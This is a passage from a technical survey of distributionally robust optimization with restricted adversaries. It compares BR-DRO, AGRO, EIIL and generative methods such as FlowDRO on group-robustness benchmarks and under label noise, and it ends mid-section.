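Setlur and colleagues call a group simple if the function that equals 1 inside it and 0 outside lies in $\mathcal{W}(\gamma)$ for a small $\gamma$. They assume that real shifts change only the shares of simple groups. Which groups count as simple depends on the chosen prior. For example, groups defined by lists would count as simple under a prior that favoured lists.

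The paper works out the case of a linear adversary with coefficients $\psi$ and a normal prior centred on zero. The description length is then $\|\psi\|^2$, up to a constant, which favours groups that lie far apart because smaller coefficients can separate them. To raise a sigmoid weight from 0.05 to 0.95, the score has to rise by about 6. If two groups lie at a distance $m$ on either side of a boundary, the coefficient vector therefore needs a norm of about $3/m$. Its squared norm is then about $9/m^2$, which is 1 for $m=3$ and 100 for $m=0.3$.

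### The trained adversary

BR-DRO's adversary doesn't receive the photo itself. It receives $f(x)$, the learner's last-layer features, and the recorded label, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1, using a separate function for each label. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\ell-\eta)\,w_\psi(f(x),y)\big] - \beta\, C(\psi)$$

where $C$ measures complexity and $\beta$ sets the strength of the limit. Weighting an example raises the first term only if its loss exceeds the threshold $\eta$. An unrestricted adversary would therefore give weight 1 to every example above the threshold and 0 to the rest, as CVaR does. An adversary that has to treat a region as one unit compares the region's mean loss with $\eta$ (in the 100-point example, any threshold between 0.42 and 2 selects only the minority). Each training step updates the learner on its weighted loss and then the adversary, with one gradient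 step each.

The simpler of the two versions is a linear adversary with $C=\|\psi\|^2$, known as an $\ell_2$ penalty.

The other is a variational information bottleneck, which limits how much information an encoding keeps about its input. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) introduced the technique in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*. A network with one hidden layer turns the features into a mean and a variance for each coordinate of a code $z$. It draws $z$ at random from that normal distribution, and an output layer computes the weight from $z$. The penalty is the KL divergence of the code's distribution from a standard normal one, averaged over the data. A coordinate with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ costs

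$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \log s^2\right)$$

The penalty is zero if the code has the same distribution for every image ($\mu=0$, $s=1$), but then it can't distinguish one image from another. To make images distinguishable, the network has to move the means apart or reduce the noise, and both raise the penalty.

The bottleneck matches the definition less well than the $\ell_2$ penalty does, because it penalizes information about each image instead of the length of the rule. Suppose the network marks 5% of the images by moving one mean from 0 to 3. Each marked image adds 4.5 to the total penalty, so the average is 0.225, whether the 5% is random or consists of all the photos with an unusual background. The random set is hard to mark because the encoder has a single hidden layer and sees only the learner's features, which are ordinary limits on capacity. Setlur and colleagues cite earlier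 arguments that the bottleneck penalty also steers a network towards simple functions.

The last-layer features create another difficulty because the learner computes its own prediction from them. In a two-class task, the learner's log-odds for "waterbird" are a linear function $v\cdot f(x)+b$. Among images labelled "waterbird", the loss is highest where the log-odds are lowest. A linear adversary with coefficients $-c\,v$ therefore ranks those images exactly by their loss, with a penalty of $c^2\|v\|^2$. So even a linear adversary can behave like CVaR, and only the penalty limits this.

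### What the theorems guarantee

The theory concerns a version of the game built on CVaR:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta}\;\max_{w\in\mathcal{W}(\gamma)}\;\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\ell-\eta)\,w\big]$$

Setlur and colleagues prove three main results about it, and $\gamma$ has a different meaning in each.

In the first, $\gamma$ is the KL budget. The theorem assumes that the loss lies between 0 and $M$ and changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the learner's $d$ parameters change. With probability $1-\epsilon$, the worst-case risk of the model learned from $n$ examples exceeds the best achievable value by at most the order of

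$$\frac{M}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma + (d+1)\log(L^2 n/\gamma) + \log n + \log(1/\epsilon)}{2n-1}}$$

A smaller budget lowers the error because fewer weightings can fit chance patterns in the sample. But for a neural network, the term in $d$ is much larger than the term in $\gamma$. A ResNet-50 has more than 20 million parameters, and Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, so the bound is far above the largest possible loss. The theorem also doesn't imply that the best achievable model is good. If the budget is large enough to isolate mislabeled examples, that model may memorize their labels.

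The next theorem assumes that the weightings are smooth functions from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, with a norm of at most $B$. A smaller $\gamma$ means smoother functions, because the kernel's eigenvalues fall faster, as $j^{-2/\gamma}$. For small enough $\gamma$, the estimation error shrinks roughly as $1/n$. The theorem also gives a bound of order $B$ on the excess risk, which is the largest gap, across weightings, between the risk of the learned model and that of the best model for that weighting. The proof bounds the size of the weights, since small weights can't change the risk much. It therefore shows that a weak adversary does little harm, but not whether that adversary favours better examples than CVaR does.

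The last theorem is about an online solver. Here $\gamma$ stands for the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can split in every possible way. The class can pick out at most about $n^\gamma$ groups among $n$ points. The adversary keeps a probability for each group and updates it exponentially according to the accumulated losses. The learner uses a no-regret method, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. After $T$ rounds, their average choices are within order $\sqrt{\gamma\log n/T}$ of the equilibrium, so doubling $\gamma$ doubles the number of rounds needed for the same precision.

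This solver would be practical only for the smallest classes. With $\gamma=3$, the adversary would have to track about $10^{11}$ groups on Waterbirds. The accompanying bound on excess risk, of order $(M/\alpha)(1-n^{-\gamma})$, is also nearly vacuous, because the last factor is 0.9998 for $\gamma=1$ and $n$ equal to the size of Waterbirds.

Most of these assumptions fail for neural networks. The equilibrium result needs a convex loss, but the practical game is not convex for either player, so Setlur and colleagues warn that it can have several equilibria or stationary points. Cross-entropy is unbounded. Training takes single gradient steps and keeps one learner instead of an average over all rounds. The theory also fixes the adversary's class in advance, but BR-DRO builds it on features that the learner is still learning from the same data.

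### Accuracy with clean labels

The experiments used a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not. Each of its 16 overlapping groups combines a label with one of eight demographic identities that a comment may mention. The table shows worst-group test accuracy over five runs, with standard errors of about a point or less.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
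|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| CVaR | 75.5 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| Class balancing | 85.8 | 80.4 | 67.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.6 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| BR-DRO, bottleneck | 86.3 | 80.9 | 68.7 |
| BR-DRO, $\ell_2$ penalty | 86.4 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.0 |

BR-DRO beats CVaR by about 11 points on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 9 on CivilComments. But the bottleneck version's average accuracy on CelebA is 86.7%, compared with 95.4% for ERM and 92.3% for Group DRO.

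Class balancing, a much simpler method that Idrissi and colleagues had proposed as a baseline, weights the classes equally and has no adversary. It comes within 0.6 points of BR-DRO on both image datasets and within 1.2 points on CivilComments. It therefore achieves most of BR-DRO's gain over ERM on these benchmarks without looking for groups.

The other, *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), is a two-stage method that involves no game. It trains an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs and records which training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the data with those examples repeated many times. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data.

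Liu and colleagues also tested whether the specific examples in the set matter. When they replaced every image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. This supports the idea behind restricted adversaries, because a weighting that only distinguishes groups could have produced nearly the same result. Removing the waterbirds on water from the set lowered accuracy by 6 points, even though the shortcut works for them. Waterbirds are the rarer class (23% of the data), so part of the method's benefit comes from balancing the classes.

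When Liu and colleagues recomputed the error set every 10 or 20 epochs of the second stage, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% and 72.1%, compared with 86.8% and 88.6% when they recomputed it every 30 or 50 epochs. They also found that CVaR's set of high-loss examples changed a great deal during training, with waterbirds on land making up anywhere from 1% to 10% of it. BR-DRO changes its weights at every step and still performs as well as a fixed error set. Changing the weights during training may therefore do less harm when they can't follow individual losses.

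### How much group labels helped

Of the methods in the table, only Group DRO trains on group labels. But according to the appendix, Setlur and colleagues tuned BR-DRO's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels for that data. They also reported results with fewer group labels, and when they had none, they tuned by average validation accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, no labels | Waterbirds, 10% labelled | CelebA, no labels | CelebA, 10% labelled |
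|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 63.9 | 74.1 | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.7 | 84.4 | 42.1 | 80.3 |
| BR-DRO, bottleneck | 69.3 | 84.9 | 52.4 | 79.9 |
| BR-DRO, $\ell_2$ penalty | 68.9 | 86.1 | 55.8 | 80.4 |

Without group labels, BR-DRO loses about 17 points on Waterbirds and 25 to 28 on CelebA. It still outperforms the other two methods by at least 5 points on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA. This advantage for the restricted adversary is clearer than any in the main table.

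BR-DRO's label-free scores are no better than those of RP-DRO, which reached 73.5% on Waterbirds and 55.8% on CelebA using Minmax selection and no group labels. This suggests that BR-DRO's much higher main scores come more from group labels than from the explicit limit on information. The comparison is rough, because the two papers used different training setups and selection rules.

A small number of labels can be enough. When Liu and colleagues reduced the Waterbirds validation set to 119 images, Just Train Twice still reached 86.9%, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many.

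### Loosening the limit

Setlur and colleagues tested the effect of adversary capacity, which the ARL paper had not done, by varying $\beta$, the strength of the bottleneck. After each epoch, they took the 10% of training images with the highest weights as the adversary's prediction of the minority. Precision is the share of these images that belong to the minority, and recall is the share of all minority images that are in this 10%.

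On Waterbirds and CelebA, BR-DRO's precision was consistently much higher than CVaR's. Loosening the bottleneck lowered BR-DRO's precision and recall until both were close to CVaR's. Late in training, BR-DRO had higher precision than Just Train Twice and about the same recall.

Precision and recall depend only on how the adversary ranks the images. Making all the weights milder wouldn't change them, so the result shows that the limit affects which examples the adversary favours, something that shrinking a nonparametric ball can't do. For both versions of the penalty, worst-group accuracy also improved only when the limit was strong and otherwise stayed close to CVaR's.

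This is more direct evidence for limiting capacity than the earlier papers provide. However, it comes from clean data with a simple, known minority, and the strength of the limit still has to be chosen. The tuned $\beta$ for the bottleneck was 0.1 on Waterbirds and CelebA, 0.02 on CivilComments and 0.005 on two datasets without known groups.

### Random label noise

Setlur and colleagues also flipped the labels of random training examples on Waterbirds and CelebA. Just Train Twice did as well as BR-DRO or slightly better on clean data, but BR-DRO did significantly better with the noisy labels, where it also beat CVaR. The paper shows these results only as curves.

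In a synthetic test, each point had one feature that followed the true label, one shortcut feature, and many random coordinates that let the learner memorize individual points. Just Train Twice mainly upweighted the mislabelled points, and the learner memorized them. BR-DRO upweighted only the minority, using a linear adversary with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. The data suited this adversary because the shortcut was a single coordinate.

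*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) also found that noise is a problem for methods based on high losses. On Waterbirds and CelebA, 10% wrong labels could already impair them. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) provides some evidence the other way. It trained ensembles on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of everyday objects and animals, with 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. Upweighting the highest losses still worked better than upweighting random examples. The paper's explanation is that wrong labels produce erratic losses, so the same mislabelled images don't dominate the selection from one epoch to the next. However, this test measured performance on unfamiliar data rather than accuracy on a neglected group.

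An adversary limited to short descriptions is still vulnerable to random label noise. If it weights examples by label and background, it can't separate waterbirds on land from landbirds on land mislabelled "waterbird". When 10% of labels are flipped, the mislabelled birds in that group outnumber the genuine ones by about seven to one. This probably helps explain why worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% on clean data to 72.9% at 10% noise and 54.3% at 20% when Jo and colleagues trained Group DRO on Waterbirds with random label flips. Group DRO chooses only four weights, so it can't have singled out individual mislabelled images.

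It isn't clear how, or how far, BR-DRO avoids the same problem. Setlur and colleagues left Group DRO out of their noise test, and Jo and colleagues didn't test BR-DRO. Jo and colleagues did succeed by using information other than the loss. They weighted each training image by how closely it matched correctly labelled validation images of the neglected groups, and still reached 85.3% on Waterbirds at 30% noise. This requires clean labels and group labels for the validation images.

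### Shifts without known groups

BR-DRO is also tested on two datasets whose shifts were not designed around a shortcut. The task in FMoW is to recognize land use in satellite images, and the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from after 2013. Camelyon17 consists of tissue slides, some showing tumours, and the test slides come from different hospitals than the training slides.

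| Method | FMoW, average | FMoW, worst region | Camelyon17, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.3 | 32.4 | 70.6 |
| CVaR | 51.5 | 31.0 | 66.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 52.1 | 31.8 | 66.3 |
| BR-DRO, bottleneck | 52.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| BR-DRO, $\ell_2$ penalty | 53.1 | 32.3 | 71.2 |
| Group DRO | 51.9 | 30.4 | 68.5 |

No method clearly improves on ERM. BR-DRO with the $\ell_2$ penalty is the only robust method that doesn't perform noticeably worse, and its 0.6-point lead on Camelyon17 is smaller than the standard error. Setlur and colleagues suggest that these shifts may partly consist of changes in simple hidden groups, but they didn't look for such groups. It is equally plausible that the restricted adversary did little harm because it found little to upweight. Reweighting can't produce slides that look like those of a new hospital, so none of these methods could have prepared the learner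 for that part of the shift.

### Systematic errors and complex groups

Random flips are a common and convenient model of wrong labels. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) uses flips with equal probability to represent human error, data corruption and malice. But people's mistakes often follow a pattern, so a set of errors can have a short description. Suppose an annotator labels every bird on a beach "waterbird". In the 1,000-photo example, "beach" takes 6 bits to describe, the same as "land background", so no value of $\gamma$ separates a minority with a short description from errors with an equally short one.

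Label errors inside a minority group cause a different problem, because they remove examples from the group. Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the small groups of Waterbirds. As the error rate rose from 10% to 60%, the worst-group accuracy of a method that corrects labels by comparing each image with its neighbours fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. For an adversary that works by label and background, a 60% error rate would leave about 22 of the 56 waterbirds on land in their group, all correctly labelled, and move the other 34 into the group of 3,500 landbirds on land. The adversary could still upweight the 22, but it would have very little data to work with.

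The assumption can also fail because the neglected group is complex. Patients with a rare disease may have little in common that a short rule could capture. BR-DRO's adversary then can't isolate them, and they get little more weight than under ERM. CVaR's guarantee would still cover them if they made up more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the data.

Setlur and colleagues tested somewhat more complex groups on CivilComments by adding every combination of two demographic identities and a label, for a total of 72 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 63.0% for Group DRO, 62.9% for the bottleneck version of BR-DRO, 61.9% for class balancing, 60.5% for Just Train Twice and 56.5% for CVaR. BR-DRO did well, but the test was mild because each new group adds only one condition to the rule.

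BR-DRO's adversary works from the learner's last-layer features, so a group must also be visible in those features for the adversary to find it. The group almost certainly is visible if the learner fails on it by relying on a shortcut, because a learner can't rely on the background, for example, unless its features encode it. But a learner may also fail on a group because its features leave out whatever makes that group different, and then the adversary can't find the group at any budget.

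## An adversary that sorts examples into groups (AGRO, 2022)

The adversaries described so far assign a weight to each example, so interpreting their output means looking for patterns among thousands of weights. *AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi et al., 2022) instead trains an adversary network to sort the examples into groups. The learner then trains much as in Group DRO, but on the groups the network chose.

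### From groups back to weights

The adversary, called the grouper, outputs a probability $P_{ig}$ that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, for each of $m$ groups. Probabilities allow the groups to overlap. The loss of a group is the average

$$L_g = \frac{\sum_i P_{ig}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i P_{ig}}$$

and the two models play

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\psi\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g, \qquad q_g \le \frac{p_g}{\alpha}$$

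where $p_g$ is the group's share of the data and $q_g$ its share of the training weight. This is CVaR with groups in place of examples.

In practice, a greedy rule replaces the inner maximum. It ranks the groups by loss, takes the worst ones until they make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, and gives them a weight of $1/\alpha$. All other groups get 0.1. AGRO therefore still reweights examples. With $\alpha=0.2$, an example that belongs entirely to a worst group has a weight of 5, and one split evenly between a worst group and another group outside the worst ones has a weight of 2.55.

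A grouper that could assign every example freely would put the fraction $\alpha$ with the highest losses into one group and reproduce CVaR. Two groups are enough for that, so a small number of groups $m$ doesn't restrict the adversary. Only the grouper's size (a two-layer network with at most 128 hidden units), its inputs and its training can restrict it.

### Why the grouper needs held-out predictions

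The grouper receives two representations of each example, one from a pretrained model and one from the same kind of model after fine-tuning on the task. It also receives the label and the class probabilities that an ERM model predicts.

A large network can memorize its training data, so its predictions on that data may not reveal where it fails. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) trained an ERM model on Waterbirds that classified every training image correctly but only 60.3% of the worst test group. Paranjape and colleagues therefore use cross-validation, splitting the training data into parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the others. If the held-out error rate matched that test result, the model would misclassify about 22 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, instead of none. *Learning to Split for Automatic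 Bias Detection* (2022) instead uses an adversary that divides the data into a training part and a test part so that a predictor trained on the first fails on the second.

A drawback of held-out predictions is that they let the grouper compute the ERM model's held-out loss from two of its inputs, since this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Mislabelled examples also stand out more in held-out predictions than in those of a network that has memorized their labels. AGRO's adversary therefore has access to a signal that the other methods try to keep their adversaries from following too closely.

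Paranjape and colleagues did not test AGRO with added label noise, but one of their examples shows the risk. With 500 groups on CelebA, one high-error group consisted of pictures of a ginger-haired celebrity whom the dataset labels as blond. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy fell when $m$ was large or $\alpha$ was very small, and they suspect this happened because the worst groups contained noisy examples or outliers.

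### A single round

The algorithm alternates between training the learner and training the grouper over many rounds, keeping one fixed while the other trains, but the experiments used only one round. The learner first trains for about three epochs with ordinary ERM, the grouper trains for one to five epochs, and then the learner trains for 10 to 20 epochs on the resulting groups. Further rounds brought no gain and would have required new features each time. Switching after every minibatch lowered worst-group accuracy.

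The grouper therefore never adapts to the robust learner. The last stage still changes the weights on the groups, but not which examples belong to them, so AGRO resembles Just Train Twice more than a continuing game between the grouper and the learner.

A randomly initialized grouper tends to put all examples into one group, which reduces training to ERM. To prevent this, Paranjape and colleagues first train the grouper to reproduce the clusters found by DOMINO, which clusters examples by representation, label and prediction together.

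The grouper's update rule is odd. It gives the worst groups a weight of $\alpha$ and the others a weight of 1, then raises the weighted total loss. If $A_i$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to one of the worst groups, that example contributes

$$\ell_i\,\big(1-(1-\alpha)A_i\big)$$

This grows as $A_i$ falls, so the update moves examples, especially those with high losses, out of the worst groups, which is the reverse of the stated aim. Giving the worst groups the larger weight would also fail, because the rule sums losses without dividing by group size, and every example would drift into the worst groups. Raising the average $L_g$ would avoid both problems, since only examples whose loss is above a group's average would move into it. Unless the code differs from the published rule, it is unclear what the trained grouper optimizes.

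### Results on known groups

The main experiments used large pretrained transformers as learners. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words are a misleading cue for contradiction, and words that appear in both sentences are a misleading cue for entailment. The table gives accuracy, averaged over three runs, on groups where a misleading cue fails or that are otherwise rare.

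| Group | ERM | Just Train Twice | EIIL or classes | AGRO | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, negation | 75.8 | 71.9 | 76.1 | 82.3 | 84.2 |
| MultiNLI, shared words | 45.5 | 48.2 | 47.0 | 51.8 | 43.1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 90.2 | 83.5 | 78.8 | 96.2 | 97.7 |
| CelebA, blond men | 39.6 | 75.8 | 55.5 | 69.2 | 86.8 |
| CelebA, blond with eyeglasses | 53.8 | 82.7 | 78.8 | 82.5 | 82.7 |
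| CivilComments, toxic, mentions Black people | 58.3 | 40.7 | 88.7 | 72.0 | 71.7 |
| CivilComments, toxic, mentions LGBTQ people | 53.1 | 43.6 | 78.4 | 66.2 | 83.8 |

AGRO improves on ERM in all of these groups and loses less than 2 points of average accuracy on any dataset. On the first group of each dataset, the one whose labels Group DRO used, AGRO is within 2 points of Group DRO except on CelebA, where it is almost 18 points behind.

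In the fourth column, only the Waterbirds result comes from running EIIL, the environment inference method of Creager and colleagues. For the other three datasets, Paranjape and colleagues used the classes as groups, on the grounds that EIIL does this on large data. Creager and colleagues describe a different split for CivilComments, into the reference model's errors and correct predictions. The method that beats AGRO by 12 to 17 points on the two CivilComments groups therefore involves no group discovery. All the CivilComments groups tested consist of toxic comments, the rarer class, so a method that simply favours that class does well.

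The ERM score on MultiNLI is also in doubt. An appendix table lists a score of 84.8% on the negation group, higher than AGRO's, for the same type of model trained for as long with a slightly smaller batch. That may be a misprint, since a larger version of the model scores 80.6% on the same group. With an older model, AGRO's lead over ERM was 1.9 points, less than the 4.4 points ERM gained from longer training with larger batches. The evidence from Waterbirds is firmer. With a weaker image model, ERM scored 52.6%, AGRO 78.9% and Group DRO 81.0%.

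Paranjape and colleagues call AGRO fully unsupervised because it selects checkpoints by accuracy on the groups it has found. But according to their appendix, they tuned $\alpha$ on the known worst group of each dataset, and $\alpha$ is one of the two settings that affect the results most.

### What the grouper adds, and how far it carries over

The ablations compare the trained grouper with plain clustering. On Waterbirds, Group DRO reached 63.9% accuracy on waterbirds on land with clusters of the fine-tuned features and 77.4% with DOMINO's clusters, both below ERM's 90.2%. Training the grouper from DOMINO's clusters raised this to 94.7%, and adding pretrained representations raised it to 96.2%. On MultiNLI, the same four setups gave, in order, 74.1%, 76.8%, 79.2% and 80.6%, against 74.0% for ERM. Adversarial training therefore improved the groups a lot on Waterbirds and a little on MultiNLI,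 regardless of how the update rule worked.

For tasks without known groups, Paranjape and colleagues tested the learner on other datasets for the same task. On seven such datasets for MultiNLI, AGRO beat ERM by 1.2 points on average (the 3% they report is a relative gain). It scored 1.5 points lower than ERM on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on shortcuts such as word overlap, even though it had improved on the shared-words group within MultiNLI. For movie reviews, the average gain over six other sentiment datasets was about 0.6 points, ranging from −3.4 to +4.7. On PAWS, which contains pairs of questions with the same words in a different order, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 41.8%, still worse than random guessing between the two answers. Training with classes as groups gave 43.7%.

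### Groups that violate an invariance condition (EIIL)

EIIL chooses its groups by a different criterion. A model's output should mean the same thing in every group (or "environment"):

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\,e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\,e_2]$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the model's representation of the input. EIIL takes a fixed reference model, usually ERM, and searches for the two environments that violate this condition most. A second model then trains from scratch on those environments, with Group DRO or with a method that penalizes such violations.

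In the search, each example has its own free probability of belonging to either environment. Suppose the labels are $\pm1$ and the reference model gives an example the score $s$, so that its margin $M=ys$ is positive if the prediction is right. EIIL measures the violation by how much an environment's loss would change if all scores were multiplied by a number slightly above 1. One example contributes

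$$-\frac{M}{1+e^{M}}$$

which is positive for errors and negative for correct predictions. Opposite signs cancel within an environment, so the best split puts all the errors on one side and all the correct predictions on the other.

This adversary has no limit on its capacity, but it can still find simple groups if the reference model is simple. In one digit task, 25% of the labels are wrong, and colour agrees with the recorded label 85% of the time in training but 10% in testing. ERM learns to rely on colour. EIIL then splits the data so that colour always matches the label in one environment and never in the other, while the digit's shape matches it 75% of the time in both. The wrong labels do little harm because they are equally common in the two environments. Creager and colleagues reached 68.4% test accuracy with EIIL, compared with 13.8% for ERM and 65.5% when using the environments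 supplied with the dataset. On a version of the Adult data whose misleading correlations reverse at test time, EIIL scored 78.8% and ARL 61.3%.

The method fails when ERM has already learned the right feature. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, built a second digit dataset with the same relationships in the training data, but made colour the dependable feature and shape the shortcut. ERM scored 80.1% and EIIL 17.8%. They also proved that inputs and labels alone never determine which features are dependable, because a different process could have produced the same data.

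Lin and colleagues' own method also trains the partition against the learner, but the partition may depend only on extra information such as a photo's date or location. They tested it on recognizing smiles in CelebA, with gender as the misleading cue. Worst-case accuracy rose from 47.6% with one extra annotation, no better than ERM, to 67.3% with seven, none of which was gender. They exclude the label from these inputs because splitting by label makes every useful feature look unstable. AGRO's grouper receives the label, which is often necessary for a loss-based adversary, as in Waterbirds.

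Waterbirds is the only dataset on which AGRO and EIIL can be compared directly. AGRO leads by 17 points there, but when the checkpoint is chosen using group labels, EIIL scores 97.0% and AGRO 96.2%. All the scores in that comparison are multiples of 1/133, so the 0.8-point difference is probably a single image.

### Can people read the groups?

Paranjape and colleagues argue that ARL's individual weights rule out a later analysis of error patterns, whereas groups can be inspected. They tested this on the five groups with the highest error rates in each of three datasets. Ten graduate students took part, with three judging each group. They saw a few members of the group and picked which of two other examples belonged to it. They chose correctly 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement among them was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect).

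Because agreement between annotators was high, the 45 judgements are weaker evidence than 45 independent ones would be. If the three annotators of each group had always agreed, 70% would mean 10 or 11 correct groups out of 15. Guessing would get at least 10 right 15% of the time and at least 11 right 6% of the time. The high agreement also means that annotators were often wrong together, presumably because they noticed a pattern that the grouper hadn't used.

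These groups also differed from the ones used to train the learner. Training used 6 to 24 groups, while the study used many more so that each contained fewer than 100 examples. Some of the study's groups do look informative. In one MultiNLI group, words like "only" and "all" went with the answer "neutral", and in another, antonyms went with "contradiction". Annotators also edited the text examples to change the model's answer, but nobody checked during the study whether the edits worked.

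People can recognize what a group of photos has in common and still be wrong about where the model fails. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photos on which an object detector did badly, and asked them to describe where it fails. They then tested each description on further photos that matched it, and counted it as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the object in general. For DOMINO's groups, 73% of the testable descriptions were correct, compared with 49% for another algorithm and 35% for random errors. Whether a description was correct was unrelated to how many of the group's photos it fitted. Three people saw the same group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time. Johnson and colleagues suspect the algorithms group together failures from a kind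 of photo that the model otherwise handles well.

Individual weights are easier to interpret than the argument for AGRO implies. Lahoti and colleagues could tell from the weights that ARL favoured high earners, and Michel and colleagues found the planted reviews near the top of RP-DRO's ranking. Groups have one advantage in that they can separate two unrelated failures with similar weights. With either method, someone has to describe the pattern and measure the learner's accuracy on new examples that fit it.

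### Later work on finding groups

More recent methods mostly find groups without training a neural grouper against the learner. Among them, KM and Jain (2026), in *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA*, stay closest to the adversarial aim. They split a table's rows into two groups to maximize the difference in how poorly a shared linear compression fits each group. The search moves one row at a time, and the only constraint on the groups is a minimum size. They then look for the features that distinguish the groups and use the split as input to a fair compression method.

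In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) group examples by a fixed rule. They measure how much closer each example's representation is to its own class's average than to the other class's, and split the data at the median. Computing this measure with the model being trained instead of a separate reference model raised worst-group accuracy from 69.0% to 78.9%. But after they refitted the last layer on validation data with group labels, both versions scored between 90% and 91%.

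*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) reverses the adversary's goal by choosing the assignment that minimizes the loss, so that each inferred environment can have its own fitted parameters.

For language models, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by how often the model currently solves them, and trains an adversary to choose only the weights on these groups. This method improved the rate of solving a problem within eight attempts by up to 13.13% over the standard method. However, grouping by difficulty is close to grouping by loss, so a problem with a wrong reference answer would end up in the hardest group with the problems the model has yet to learn.

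## Adversaries that generate new examples

All the adversaries described so far reweight examples already in the data, either individually or by group. On Camelyon17, for instance, no weighting of the training slides could reproduce the look of slides from a new hospital. An adversary that generates new examples can in principle produce such inputs.

Unlike a reweighted real photo, a generated photo has no label, so the method must either copy a label from a real example or let the adversary generate one with the photo. Because the adversary is trained to raise the learner's loss, it can easily do so by producing examples with wrong labels. This was one reason Michel and colleagues trained their learner only on real sentences.

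Some tasks avoid most of the problem. A shop deciding how much stock to order needs only a demand figure, from which it can calculate the cost of any order. In forecasting, a generated series can include the later value that the learner has to predict. But an adversary could still generate a series whose later value has little to do with the earlier ones.

The methods also differ in how they use the network. FlowDRO and a related method from December 2025 define the uncertainty set as a Wasserstein ball, without a network, and then use a network to find or store the worst distribution in it. In GAS-DRO and Generative DRO, as in parametric DRO, a generative model helps define the set.

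### Moving the data with a transport map

The squared Wasserstein-2 distance between $p$ and $q$ is the smallest average squared distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other. If $p$ has a density, a transport map $T$, which sends each point $x$ to a new point $T(x)$, can describe this movement. With a penalty instead of a fixed radius, the game is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_T\;\mathbb{E}_p\left[\ell(\theta;T(x))-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\,\|T(x)-x\|^2\right]$$

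where a larger $\gamma$ makes movement cheaper. $T$ can be practically any function, so this adversary is as free as the Wasserstein ball itself.

The best map treats each point separately. In the earlier example with $p=N(0,1)$ and a loss of $x^2$, the point $x$ moves to the $v$ that maximizes $v^2-(v-x)^2/(2\gamma)$, which is $v=x/(1-2\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.25$, every $x$ doubles and the expected loss rises from 1 to 4. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 or above, there is no maximum because the loss grows at least as fast as the penalty as $|v|$ increases.

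Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, sought a map that also applies to points outside the training set. The standard approach finds a worst case made up of separate points by solving a linear program with on the order of $n^2$ variables for $n$ training examples, or about 25 million for 5,000 images. A classifier optimized against this worst case is also defined only at those points, so it can't classify a new image.

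The FlowDRO method represents $T$ by a flow, a network that moves points along continuous, reversible paths. The flow is a sequence of smaller networks, or blocks, which FlowDRO trains one after another. Each block starts from where the earlier ones left the points and moves them further.

The running example shows why small steps help. Suppose that each block solves the penalized problem with $\gamma=0.1$, starting from the previous block's output. Each block then multiplies every point by 1.25, so three blocks multiply it by about 1.95, close to the doubling that a single step achieves with $\gamma=0.25$. Each of these small problems has a clear maximum. But if each block penalizes only its own step, the penalties add up to less than a penalty on the full distance would. The three squared steps sum to $0.31x^2$, whereas the squared distance from $x$ to $1.95x$ is $0.91x^2$. More blocks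 would move the points further, so the size of the set depends on the number of blocks as well as on $\gamma$.

FlowDRO mainly searches for the worst distribution for a fixed decision rule, for example to stress-test a power network, though an iterative version also trains the learner. Xu and colleagues rely on its neural network to regularize the solution implicitly, so that the worst-case distribution is continuous. In practice, the network therefore excludes some distributions in the ball that formally defines the uncertainty set.

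### A network that copies the adversary

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, train the map alongside the learner. The algorithm keeps a movable copy $v_i$ of each training point $x_i$, starting at $v_i=x_i$. For each batch of $m$ points it makes the updates

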